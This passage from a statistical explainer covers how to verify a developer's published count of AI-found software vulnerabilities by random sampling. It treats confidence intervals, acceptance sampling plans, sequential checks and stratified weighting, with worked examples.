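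In the example this is (0.9064 ± 0.0345) / 1.0128, or 86.1% to 92.9%. Multiplying by 37,966 gives roughly 32,700 to 35,300 real findings. About one such check in twenty will produce a range that misses the true number, and a checker can't tell from the result whether theirs did.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses binomial probabilities instead of standard errors. Its lower end is the value of p at which the chance of seeing 270 or more real findings is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the chance of seeing 270 or fewer is 2.5%. Solving for both with statistical software gives 86.0% to 93.2%, or about 32,700 to 35,400 findings.

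Statisticians disagree about which interval to prefer. The exact interval covers the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, while the Wilson interval covers it about 95% of the time on average and can fall short for particular values of p. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson's for small samples. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals and calculates that they are longer by about 1/n on average, which is a third of a percentage point for 300 checks. An exact interval is a sensible choice for a formal check because the extra length is small and the developer or its critics may dispute the result.

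Both are safer than the formula in most introductory textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which here gives 86.6% to 93.4%. That formula works badly when nearly all findings are real or nearly all are false. Brown and colleagues calculated how often its 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does 94.5% of the time with 591 checks, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. If reviewers confirmed all 300 sampled findings, the textbook formula would give a range from 100% to 100%, as if they had checked the entire list. The exact interval would run from 98.8% to 100%.

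For short lists, the checker can apply the same logic to the hypergeometric distribution to get a whole-number range for M, as in the ten-item example. Bartroff and colleagues developed a fast way to find the shortest such ranges and released it as a free software package, hyperMCI.

### Why the length of the list hardly matters

Many people expect a longer list to need a proportionally larger sample. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, asked 30 statistics students whether a reliable estimate requires a sample of at least 10% of the population. At the start of the course, 16 of them thought so. By the end, after they had drawn samples of many sizes and compared the results, only two did.

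The margin of error depends mainly on the number of findings checked, not on their share of the list. A 10% sample of a 400-item list is 40 findings, which gives a margin of up to 15 percentage points on each side. A 10% sample of Anthropic's list is 3,797 findings, which gives a margin of at most 1.5 points.

The length of the list enters through the finite population correction, a factor by which the checker multiplies the standard error:

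√((N − n)/(N − 1))

OpenStax's textbook chapter *Finite Population Correction Factor* explains that draws stop being independent as the sample takes up more of the population. The correction factor multiplies the margin of error. For 300 findings out of 37,966, the factor is 0.996, which reduces the margin from 3.39 points to 3.38. For 300 out of 600, it is 0.71, which reduces the margin to 2.4 points. If the checker examines every finding, the factor is zero and there is no sampling error.

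The correction also works with the Wilson interval. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* replaces n in Wilson's equation with an effective sample size, the size of the simple sample that would be equally precise. Here the effective size is n(N − 1)/(N − n), or about 302 instead of 300, and the interval is still 86.1% to 92.9% after rounding.

To plan a check, the parties first choose a margin of error, d, written as a proportion, so that 3 points is 0.03. For an unlimited list, the required number of checks is

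n₀ = z²p(1 − p)/d²

and for a list of N findings it falls to n = n₀/(1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). Since nobody knows p beforehand, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 3 points then needs about 1,067 checks for an unlimited list and 1,038 for Anthropic's. The table gives the numbers for 95% confidence, rounded to the nearest whole finding.

| Margin on each side | List of 1,000 | List of 37,966 | Unlimited list | List of 37,966, if about 90% is real |
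|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 88 | 96 | 96 | 35 |
| 5 points | 278 | 380 | 384 | 138 |
| 3 points | 516 | 1,038 | 1,067 | 380 |
| 2 points | 706 | 2,258 | 2,401 | 845 |
| 1 point | 906 | 7,665 | 9,604 | 3,169 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many checks on a long list, so margins below 2 or 3 points quickly require very large samples. The last column is only for planning. If the true rate is nearer 50% than assumed, the margin will be wider than planned, and the checker has to report the wider one.

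By November, Anthropic's outside firms had completed six times as many reviews as are needed for a margin of error of 3 percentage points. These formulas do not apply to their results, however, because the firms did not draw the findings at random.

### When every checked finding is real

Reviewers who find no false findings in a random sample cannot conclude that the whole list is real, but they can put an upper limit on the share that is false. If that share is q, one randomly drawn finding is real with probability 1 − q, and n of them are all real with probability (1 − q)^n, or slightly less on a finite list. If 5% of the list is false, a sample of 58 contains no false findings 5.1% of the time, and a sample of 59 contains none 4.8% of the time. A larger false share would make a clean sample even less likely, so after 59 clean checks reviewers can say with 95% confidence that less than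 5% of the list is false.

The number of clean checks needed is the smallest whole n for which (1 − q)^n is at most 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q). Showing that less than 1% is false takes 299 clean checks. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the upper limit on the false share after n clean checks is about 3/n.

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that a side effect's absence from a trial does not mean the drug never causes it. The numbers 59 and 299 also appear in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), which uses the same arithmetic. Engineers who take 59 random measurements can be 95% confident that the largest exceeds at least 95% of all values.

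These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of underestimating the false share. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for that error, so its upper limit after 59 clean checks is 6.1%, and 72 clean checks are needed to bring it below 5%. A report should specify which kind it uses.

A list is likely to pass all 59 random checks only if almost all of its findings are real. Among the findings that Anthropic's firms had reviewed by November, 5.8% were false. A list with that share of false findings would pass all 59 checks only about 3% of the time. If the parties reject a list after one failed check, they would reject even a list with 1% false findings 45% of the time.

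### What the range covers

The range of 32,700 to 35,300 applies only to findings on the list the developer froze. A sample drawn from Anthropic's list in May would not cover the candidates added by November, and a later model may make different kinds of mistakes. If the developer later removes duplicates, the reviewers do not need to start again as long as the removals do not depend on which findings were sampled. The sampled findings that remain are then a smaller random sample of the corrected list.

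The range also depends on what the reviewers counted as real. If reviewers of the same 300 findings had instead asked whether an attacker could use each flaw, and said yes for 150, the range would be 44% to 56% of the list. The verdicts apply to particular versions of the software on a particular date, and the range does not account for reviewers' mistakes.

Someone who picks an unchecked finding at random has about a 90% chance of getting a real one. The sample doesn't make each unchecked finding 90% likely to be real, because a person looking at a particular finding usually knows more about it. A memory error that an automatic tool has confirmed is more likely to be real than a suspected flaw in a permission check. The sample may also include no findings from a given project. If a project has 100 candidates on the list, on average less than one of them will be among the 300. Findings cluster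 in projects, which isn't a problem when the checker draws them individually, but drawing whole projects would require a different calculation.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All these calculations assume that the checker decided how many findings to examine without looking at the results. Suppose only 80% of a long list is real, and the checker plans to examine 300 findings in random order but will stop after 10 or 20 if at least 90% of those examined so far are real. The checker has a 38% chance of being able to stop after 10 and a 41% chance of being able to stop by 20. If the checker always examined all 300, the chance of finding that at least 90% were real would be less than 1 in 50,000.

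Reporting an interval helps, because a result of 9 out of 10 has a Wilson interval of about 60% to 98%, which includes the true rate of 80%. But a 95% interval can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time if the checker can choose when to stop. If the checker computes a 95% interval at five evenly spaced points during a large review, the chance that at least one of them misses the true rate is about 14%. A checker who stops at whichever point looks best may report an interval that misses.

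To show with 95% confidence that less than 5% of a list is false, reviewers need 59 checks if they find no false items, or 93 if they find one. Reviewers who planned 59 checks and found one false item might decide to continue to 93 and claim success if they find no more. If exactly 5% of the list is false, they have a 4.8% chance of finding no false items in the first 59 checks, and continuing adds a 2.6% chance of claiming success. The total chance of a wrong claim is 7.5%, above the 5% that 95% confidence allows, although each calculation would be correct on its own.

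The simplest protection is to write the sample size into the agreement before anyone generates the random seed, then check and report every finding drawn. If money or time runs out, the reviewers can still use the findings they have checked as a smaller random sample, with a wider interval, provided they worked in the order drawn and did not stop because of the results.

A checker who wants to be able to stop early needs a method designed for that. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct confidence sequences, which are series of ranges, one for each sample size, that have, say, a 95% probability of all containing the true value. The checker can look at the range after every finding and stop at any point, and the guarantee still holds. In one of their examples, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and after 61 draws a checker could conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green.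 The range at any particular sample size is usually wider than an ordinary interval for a sample of that size fixed in advance. For a vulnerability list, where each review takes skilled work, the chance to stop after a few dozen clear results may justify the wider ranges.

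## Acceptance sampling for the list as a whole

A regulator deciding whether to rely on a developer's total needs a yes or a no, which a confidence interval does not give. Everyone involved will trust the answer more if the parties agree on the decision rule before they see any results. Manufacturers have used such rules, known as acceptance sampling, for almost a century to decide whether to accept goods that they cannot inspect in full. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, "not to estimate the quality of the lot".

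### Building a plan

A lot is a batch that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. The inspector draws n items at random and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective, where c is called the acceptance number. Here the lot is the frozen list of findings, and a defective item is a false finding.

Before choosing n and c, the parties have to agree on four other numbers. In the example, they tolerate a list with 5% false findings and aim to reject one with 15%.

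| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable quality level (AQL) | Share of false findings at which a list should almost always pass | 5% |
| Rejectable quality level (RQL) | Share of false findings at which a list should almost always fail | 15% |
| Producer's risk | Chance of rejecting a list that is exactly at the AQL | At most 5% |
| Consumer's risk | Chance of accepting a list that is exactly at the RQL | At most 10% |

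NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the rejectable level the "lot tolerance percent defective" and gives 1% to 20% as typical values for both the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's have become standard.

For a long list, the chance of passing is the binomial probability of drawing c or fewer false findings. The sample size n and the limit c are then chosen by trial and error. With c = 6, it takes 68 checks to bring the consumer's risk below 10%, but a list with 5% false findings would then fail 5.3% of the time, which is slightly too often. With c = 7, the smallest sample that meets both limits is 77. Two more checks lower the consumer's risk from 9.3% to 7.9%, with a producer's risk of 4.4%, so the plan used here is n = 79 and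 c = 7.

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the share of false findings. The table gives points on the curve, with the number of false findings each share would mean on Anthropic's November list of 37,966 candidates.

| Share of the list that is false | False findings on a list of 37,966 | Chance that the list passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 759 | Over 99.9% |
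| 5% | 1,898 | 95.6% |
| 8% | 3,037 | 70.3% |
| 10% | 3,797 | 46.0% |
| 12% | 4,556 | 25.4% |
| 15% | 5,695 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 7,593 | 0.6% |

A list with 10% false findings, twice the tolerated share, passes nearly half the time, so acceptance does not show that at most 5% of the findings are false. The share is probably below 15%, because a list with 15% or more false findings would have passed at most 8% of the time. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes the same mistake in industry, where most people take the AQL for an upper limit on defects in accepted goods, although a plan with an AQL of 1% may pass half of the lots that are 10% defective.

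Only a check of the whole list would separate good lists from bad ones perfectly. A partial check needs more items when the two quality levels are closer together. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a lot of 500 items needs 51 checks to separate 5% defective from 15%, with a consumer's risk of 20%. Separating 5% from 8% takes 226 checks, nearly half the lot. On a list as long as Anthropic's, lowering the rejectable level from 15% to 10% would raise the number of checks from 79 to about 230.

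### How far a pass should change a reader's mind

The operating characteristic curve gives the chance that a list of known quality will pass. A reader instead knows that the list passed and wants to estimate its quality. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works through this problem for AI-written summaries and reports when a reviewer can check only some of the claims.

In their example, a document contains 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer checks five at random. The document passes if all five are true, which happens with probability C(38, 5) / C(40, 5), or about 76%. A document with no false claims always passes. If a reader initially thought that the two kinds of document were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a document that passed has no false claims:

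0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.763) = 0.57

Bańka and Chudziak call this the predictive value of a pass. Here the check raised the reader's confidence only from 50% to 57%, because a bad document would probably have passed too.

The predictive value of a pass falls as a document gets longer if the number of errors stays the same. Bańka and Chudziak built test documents from claims that earlier researchers had labelled as supported or unsupported. When a document contained two unsupported claims and five claims were checked, it passed 22% of the time if it had 10 claims and 88% of the time if it had 80. The predictive value of a pass fell from 82% to 53%. To keep it at 80% or more, a reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. These experiments confirm the formula but do not test real reviewing, because the labels stood in for a reviewer who never makes mistakes.

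This is consistent with the rule that a list's length hardly matters. The number of errors stayed at two while the document grew, so the share of errors shrank from 20% to 2.5%. When Bańka and Chudziak instead kept the share at 20%, the predictive value fell only from 82% to 76%.

The same reasoning works for shares of false findings, which is useful because nobody expects a list of 37,966 candidates to be free of errors. Suppose a reader thinks that false shares of 5%, 10% and 15% are equally likely, and the list then passes the 79-check plan. The probabilities become 64%, 31% and 5%, so a share of 15% is now unlikely but there is still a substantial chance of 10%. The result also depends on the reader's initial probabilities. A reader who considered only 5% and 15%, and thought 15% four times as likely, should after a pass be about 75% confident that the share is 5%.

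A developer could also cheat by padding the list with trivial findings. A list of 10,000 findings with 1,500 false ones passes the 79-check plan about 8% of the time. If the developer adds 20,000 real but trivial bugs that are easy to find, the false share drops to 5% and the list passes 96% of the time, even though all 1,500 false findings are still on it. To prevent this, the definition of a finding has to exclude trivial bugs, or the parties have to set separate standards for different severities.

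### Plans that need fewer checks

A zero-acceptance plan rejects the list if the sample contains even one false finding. It needs 15 checks instead of 79 to keep the consumer's risk below 10% for a list with 15% false findings. But it is harder on the developer, because it rejects a list with 5% false findings 54% of the time, and even one with 1% false findings 14% of the time. Such plans make sense where a single defect is serious. SAE's *Statistical Product Acceptance Requirements Using Attribute or Variable Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans*, a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, allows them.

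Double sampling lets the inspector decide early when the first results are clear. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a lot of 1,000 items with an acceptable defect level of 1% and a rejectable level of 5%. Under the single plan, the inspector checks 134 items and accepts the lot if there are at most three defects. Under the double plan, the inspector checks 88 items, accepts the lot if there is at most one defect and rejects it if there are four or more. If there are two or three, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the combined total is at most four. The two plans protect the buyer almost equally well, but the double plan needs fewer checks on average, 106 for a lot with 1% defects and 113 for a lot with 5%. The drawback is that a lot needing the second sample takes 176 checks.

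Under a sequential plan, the checker decides after every item whether to accept the list, reject it or continue. In the example of 5% and 15%, the checker can keep a running score that starts at 1. A false finding is three times as likely on the bad list as on the good one (0.15/0.05), so it multiplies the score by 3. A real finding is slightly less likely on the bad list (0.85/0.95), so it multiplies the score by 0.895. The checker rejects the list if the score reaches 18 (0.90/0.05) and accepts it if the score falls to 0.105 (0.10/0.95). These limits keep the risk of rejecting a good list close to 5% and the risk of accepting a bad one close to 10%.

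The list passes after 21 checks if none of them turns up a false finding, and it is rejected if three of the first six do. A list with 5% false findings needs about 40 checks on average, half as many as the single plan. Lists with about 9% false findings need the most checks on average, because real and false findings then roughly cancel out in the score.

Sequential sampling saves the most checks when the goods are nearly perfect. The ISO standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) puts the maximum saving at 85% of the checks a single plan would need, compared with 75% for plans with several stages and 37% for double plans. Because a sequential inspection can run long, the standard also caps the sample size, and the inspector must decide when the cap is reached. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* describes the plans as mainly for samples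 from a production process, but also usable on a large single lot if its expected share of defects is well below 10%.

Vulnerability reviews are expensive, which favors a sequential plan, but they are also slow. ISO warns that sequential plans take much longer than single ones when each test is long and inspectors could run many at once. Six firms working in parallel might finish 79 reviews sooner than one team could finish 40 one after another. A double plan is a reasonable compromise, since the firms can do the reviews within each stage in parallel. ISO forbids inspectors to switch types of plan after they have started.

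### Streams of lots and single lots

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the first tables of sampling plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. In the Second World War, the American military applied acceptance sampling to bullets, since testing a bullet uses it up. The military's tables became the standard MIL-STD-105, which factories around the world also adopted for civilian goods. *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1)* (1995) cancelled the last version in February 1995 and directed buyers to civilian standards such as the American Z1.4.

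The international successor is the ISO 2859 series. Part 1 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) came out in its third edition in January 2026, replacing the edition of 1999. It covers a continuing series of lots from one producer. For such a series, the buyer's protection comes largely from switching rules, which make inspection stricter when quality falls. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* sets out the rules in the older standards:

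- Inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection if they reject two of five consecutive lots.
- They return to normal after accepting five lots in a row.
- They may move to reduced inspection after ten lots in a row without a rejection.
- They stop inspecting altogether if five consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives sample sizes and acceptance limits for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items with an AQL of 1.5%. Under normal inspection, inspectors check 125 items and accept the lot if they find no more than five defects. Tightened inspection uses the same sample size but lowers the limit to three defects, while reduced inspection uses a sample of 50. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds a procedure that lets inspectors skip some randomly chosen lots from a producer with a consistently good record.

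Switching rules cannot protect a buyer who buys only once. For a single lot or a very short series, Part 2 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) offers plans chosen by the quality level the buyer wants to reject, usually with a consumer's risk below 10%. These plans suit a one-time check of a published total.

A developer that adds thousands of candidates every few months could instead treat each month's additions as a lot and use the switching rules. But Part 1 applies only to lots from one production process, and a new model or a change in how the model filters its reports is in effect a new process. Anthropic's November total mixes findings from several Claude models. Each model would need its own series of lots, and one that the company soon replaces may not produce enough lots for the rules to work.

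Developers often publish a true-positive rate, and testing that claim requires a different kind of plan. Part 4 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) covers checks of a declared quality level, including checks of data and records. ANSI's *ISO 2859-4:2020 Assessment of Declared Quality Levels* explains that ISO wrote these plans for formal reviews and audits, whereas the acceptance plans serve as practical rules between two parties. The Part 4 plans mainly protect an honest developer from being wrongly contradicted. In three of the four groups of plans, the inspector has at most a 5% chance of contradicting a correct declaration. The plans limit the risk of missing a wrong declaration to 10% only when the true share of defects exceeds the declared share by a stated multiple. A result of "not contradicted" can therefore be weak evidence, and readers need to know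 the multiple to judge it.

### Deciding what rejection means

In industry, the inspector works for the buyer or at least independently of production. Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, told its inspectors that inspection "represents the user". A list of findings can be inspected with the same independence if an independent checker draws the sample. Anthropic's current reviews do not work this way, because the developer hires the reviewing firms and they start with the findings that the model rated most severe.

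The consequences of rejection carry over less well from factories to lists of vulnerabilities. A factory sends a bad lot back at the supplier's cost, which gives the supplier a reason to improve. Nobody can send back a list of vulnerabilities, and the real ones stay in the software whatever the inspector decides. If 20% of the findings on Anthropic's list were false, the list would almost certainly fail the 79-check plan, but it would still contain about 30,000 real findings, so its failure would be no evidence that the model is harmless.

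A developer that wants its model to look less capable may welcome the rejection of its list of dangerous findings. The producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a sound list, then falls on the public, which may dismiss that list, so the parties should set this risk lower than the usual 5%. They also have to agree in advance on what follows a rejection.

One option is to review a rejected list in full and remove its false findings. Industry calls this rectifying inspection, and Dodge and Romig designed their tables for it. With the 79-check plan, the share of false findings remaining, averaged over many lists, would never exceed about 5.7%, however bad the lists were to begin with. Sampling alone cannot guarantee this. NIST calls this maximum the average outgoing quality level. However, reviewing a long list in full takes a lot of work. If Anthropic's list had 10% false findings, the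 expected number of reviews, averaged over passes and failures, would be about 20,500, more than three times as many as its outside firms had completed by November. Full review is realistic only if the developer divides the list into much smaller lots.

The developer could instead withdraw its headline figure and replace it with an estimate from the sample, which requires no further reviews. If the checker found 12 false findings among the 79, a 95% confidence interval for the number of real findings on the list would be about 28,600 to 34,600. Readers would then learn roughly how many findings are real, not only that the list was rejected.

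The developer could also correct the list and resubmit it. Unrestricted resubmission would defeat the check. A developer that submitted an unchanged list with 10% false findings up to three times, with a new sample each time, would have an 84% chance of passing at least once. The American military specification *MIL-DTL-642E* lets a contractor resubmit a rejected lot after correcting it or removing the defective items, but the lot then undergoes tightened inspection and the contractor must disclose the earlier rejection.

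In the example, tightening could mean keeping 79 checks but allowing at most five false findings. A list with 10% false findings would then pass 19% of the time instead of 46%, and one with 15% would pass 1.6% of the time. The developer would face a greater risk of failing, because a list with 5% false findings would fail one time in five. If quality stays poor, another military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, lets the government stop accepting a product until the contractor has removed the causes. Readers of a published list could similarly disregard new totals until the developer has fixed whatever produces the false findings.

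### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who became famous for teaching quality control in Japan, thought that acceptance sampling was usually a mistake. Baudin recounts that Deming's *Out of the Crisis* (1986) denounced it as a waste of money which guarantees that "some customers will get defective products". Deming argued that a buyer should inspect either everything or nothing. The choice depends on comparing the share of defects with a ratio:

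cost of inspecting one item / cost of letting one defective item through

Suppose reviewing a finding takes four hours, and a false finding that slips through wastes 40 hours of other people's time. Reviews then save time overall only if more than 10% of findings are false. If 5% are false, each four-hour review saves two hours on average, so it is better to review none. If 15% are false, each review saves six hours on average, so it is better to review them all. Since the comparison is the same for every finding, reviewing only some of them never saves the most time.

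Deming had already argued in 1950 that if a process produces defects independently and at a steady rate, the number of defects in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the lot, just as ten coin tosses don't help predict the next ten. A buyer who knows the rate therefore learns nothing about the remaining items from a sample.

Both arguments assume that the buyer knows the defect rate, or at least which side of the ratio it falls on. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) notes that the all-or-nothing rule holds only under certain conditions. A reader of a developer's list doesn't know what share of the findings is false, and the purpose of the check is to find out. When the rate is unknown, a random sample does provide information about the rest of the list. Sampling could be the first step in applying Deming's rule, by showing whether the share of false findings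 is high enough to justify reviewing them all.

Deming preferred to improve the process so that nobody has to sort good items from bad. A developer can do this by making its model better at filtering out false reports, but an outsider doesn't control the process and can only judge the result. Not everyone in Deming's circle rejected acceptance sampling outright. *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969), a paper on the Deming Institute's website, lists it, "where appropriate", as a use of statistics.

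The objection is strongest where defects are very rare. Baudin considers a supplier of car parts with three defects in its last million parts. Inspecting 260 parts from a delivery of 1,000 raises the chance that the rest contain no defect from 99.6% to only 99.7%. Defects are far more common in lists of AI findings. About one in 17 of the findings that Anthropic's firms had reviewed by November was false.

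Deming's rule still applies to people who use findings one at a time. A maintainer who receives a report from an accepted list has to decide whether to reproduce the bug before changing code. The list's overall result can help the maintainer estimate the chance that the report is false. But if a mistaken patch would cause serious problems, every report needs its own check.

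## Stratified, clustered and severity-weighted samples

A simple random sample gives every finding the same chance of selection, but the checker usually knows something about each finding before sampling. The model has rated its severity, the list names the project, and an automatic tool may already have confirmed a crash. The checker can use this information to get a narrower range from the same number of reviews, or to learn more about the findings that matter most. The checked findings are then no longer representative of the list, so the checker has to weight the results.

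### When to divide the list

For a stratified sample, the checker divides the frozen list into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. One reason to do this is to protect against an unlucky draw, as the university lecture *Stratified Sampling* explains. Suppose 200 of the 23,019 candidates on Anthropic's May 2026 list were critical. A simple random sample of 600 would contain about five of them on average, and would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing two or fewer. Sampling the critical findings separately lets the checker choose how many to include.

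The other main reason to stratify is precision. In a simple random sample, chance affects how many findings come from each group, which adds error if the groups have different true-positive rates. A stratified sample fixes those numbers in advance. A later lecture from the same course, also called *Stratified Sampling*, gives an example with two groups of equal size. If the rates are 40% and 60%, a simple random sample needs only 4% more items than a stratified one to be equally precise. If they are 10% and 90%, it needs 2.8 times as many.

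The most useful strata are therefore those that best separate real findings from false ones, and severity may not do this best. If 90% of the severe findings on the May list and 70% of the others are real, stratifying by severity saves only about 4% of the reviews. An automatic test might separate them better. If a tool confirmed a crash for half of the findings, and 98% of those were real compared with 54% of the rest, a simple random sample would need about 36% more reviews than a stratified one. Stratifying by bug type can also help, because tools confirm memory errors more easily than faulty permission checks. Stratifying by model version is useful when readers want a separate rate for each model.

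The checker can divide the list only by labels that every finding has before the draw. Claude's severity ratings can be used, but not the reviewing firms' ratings, which exist only for reviewed findings. According to Anthropic's glossary, a finding's bug class can change between updates, so the frozen list should include the labels as well as the findings.

Too many strata leave too few reviews in each. Four severity levels, ten bug types and three models make 120 strata, so 600 reviews would allow only five per stratum. The lecture requires at least two items per stratum, since variation within a stratum can't be estimated from one item. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets sampling rules for audits of EU regional and social spending, requires at least three items per randomly sampled stratum and at least 30 in total.

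### Putting the groups back together

Anthropic's model rated 6,202 of the May findings as high or critical, which leaves 16,817 others. Suppose a checker draws 300 from each group and finds that 270 of the severe findings (90%) and 210 of the others (70%) are real. Pooling the results gives 480 out of 600, or 80%. That is too high an estimate for the full list, because severe findings make up half of the sample but only 27% of the list.

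The stratified estimator weights each group's rate by the group's share of the list:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …, where Wₕ = Nₕ/N

Here Nₕ is the number of findings in group h and p̂ₕ is the share of its checked findings that are real. The result is 0.269 × 90% + 0.731 × 70%, or 75.4%, which corresponds to about 17,350 real findings. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, combines the uncertainty from each group:

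V = Σ Wₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

The symbol Σ means a sum over all groups, and nₕ is the number checked in group h. The 95% margin of error is 1.96√V, which here is 3.9 percentage points and gives a range of about 16,500 to 18,200 real findings. The pooled rate of 80% would imply 18,415, which is outside this range.

Like the textbook interval, this formula gives zero uncertainty for any group in which every checked finding is real, so the checker should also report an exact interval for that group.

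The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives the same answer in a form that works for any random design:

M̂ = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum is over the checked findings, where yᵢ is 1 if finding i is real and 0 if it is false, and πᵢ is its probability of selection. Each severe finding had a 300 in 6,202 chance of being selected, so each one checked represents 20.7 findings on the list. Each checked finding that isn't severe represents 56.1. The estimate is 270 × 20.7 + 210 × 56.1, again about 17,350.

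The method works because a real finding with selection probability πᵢ adds 1/πᵢ to the total when it is selected and nothing otherwise. Over all possible draws it adds exactly 1 on average, so the estimates average out to the true number of real findings. This fails for any real finding with no chance of selection, because it never adds anything.

A finding keeps its weight even if the reviewer changes its severity. Suppose three of the 300 less severe findings in the sample turn out to be critical. Each represents 56 findings, so the model underrated an estimated 168 or so critical flaws across the list. With only three cases, the range is wide, roughly 35 to 490. But a checker who examined only the highly rated findings would have missed the problem.

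### Weights in a study of vulnerability detectors

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, used a stratified check for a similar problem. They ran 11 vulnerability detectors, some based on language models and others on hand-written rules, on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. They sampled up to 300 warnings from each detector on each project, for a total of 6,442. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then judged whether each sampled warning was real.

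The researchers checked some of Codex's verdicts by hand to estimate how reliable it was. For each detector and project, they sampled up to five warnings that Codex had called real and up to five that it had called false. Codex was right in 94.4% of the 621 sampled verdicts (197 "real" and 424 "false"). Weighting the sample to match the 6,442 warnings raised the estimate to 98.2%.

Codex was right in 94.4% of the verdicts that people checked, and its estimated accuracy on the whole set, after weighting, was 98.2%. The two figures differ because the sample overrepresented small groups. Codex had called 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings false, so the researchers checked 36% of its "real" verdicts and only 7% of its "false" ones. The weighted figure is higher because Codex did better in the groups containing most of the warnings.

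Li and colleagues calculated the precision of the weighted estimate with a stratified variance and a finite population correction. Five checks per group is still very few. When Codex had called 300 of a detector's warnings on one project false, each check represented 60 warnings, so one mistake would have lowered the weighted accuracy by almost one percentage point.

The researchers also used this method to check how Codex had sorted the 5,896 false warnings by cause. They reviewed up to five warnings for each combination of detector, cause and programming language. Codex had named the right cause in 87.8% of the 425 they reviewed, or 92.5% after weighting.

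Li and colleagues did not weight the detectors' own error rates, which makes a large difference for CodeQL, a widely used rule-based tool. CodeQL produced 6,774 warnings on the projects written in C and C++, all but 429 of them from GPAC, a multimedia program. The researchers sampled 300 of the GPAC warnings, of which Codex classified 76% as false, and all 429 warnings from the other projects, most of which had higher error rates. Pooling the 729 sampled warnings gives the published rate of 86% false, while weighting GPAC by its actual number of warnings gives 77%. The paper accurately labels its figure a "sampled" false discovery rate, but a reader who applied it to all of CodeQL's warnings would overstate the number of false ones by about 600.

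### Dividing 600 reviews between two groups

Before the draw, the checker has to decide how many reviews each group gets. The simplest rule is proportional allocation, which gives each group the same share of the reviews as it has of the list. Neyman allocation instead minimises the margin for the whole list. According to *Stratified Sampling*, Alexander Chuprov worked it out in 1923, and Jerzy Neyman rediscovered it in 1934. The rule is

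nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σ NₕSₕ

where Sₕ is the standard deviation within group h. For findings that are either real or false, this is very close to √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). It is largest at a rate of 50% and zero when all findings are real or all are false. Neyman allocation therefore assigns more reviews to groups that are large or hard to predict.

The checker doesn't know the rates yet, so it has to assume them. The European regulation suggests basing such values on a small pilot sample, earlier results or professional judgement. This plan assumes 90% for the severe group, close to what Anthropic reported for the severe findings reviewed by May. The 70% for the others is a guess, because reviewers had examined so few of them.

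With these rates, S is 0.3 for the severe group and 0.458 for the others. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 1,861 and 7,707, so the severe group gets 600 × 1,861/9,567, or 117 reviews, and the others get 483. The table compares this plan with four alternatives. All margins are at 95% confidence and include the finite population correction.

| Plan | Severe findings checked | Others checked | Margin, whole list | Margin, severe group | Margin, others |
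|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 162 | About 438 | 3.4 points | About 4.6 points | About 4.2 points |
| Proportional | 162 | 438 | 3.3 points | 4.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Neyman | 117 | 483 | 3.3 points | 5.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Equal | 300 | 300 | 3.9 points | 3.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Compromise | 200 | 400 | 3.4 points | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |

Neyman allocation gives the severe group 19% of the reviews, although that group makes up 27% of the list. The formula assigns more reviews, relative to its size, to the group whose verdicts are harder to predict, and it has no term for danger.

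Neyman and proportional allocation work best for estimating the total number of real findings, and the difference between them is too small to matter here. An equal split is better for estimating how many severe vulnerabilities an attacker could obtain. It puts the number of real findings in the severe group at about 5,580, plus or minus 205, compared with plus or minus 334 under Neyman allocation. It also compares the two groups more precisely, with a margin of 6.1 percentage points on the difference between their rates instead of 6.7.

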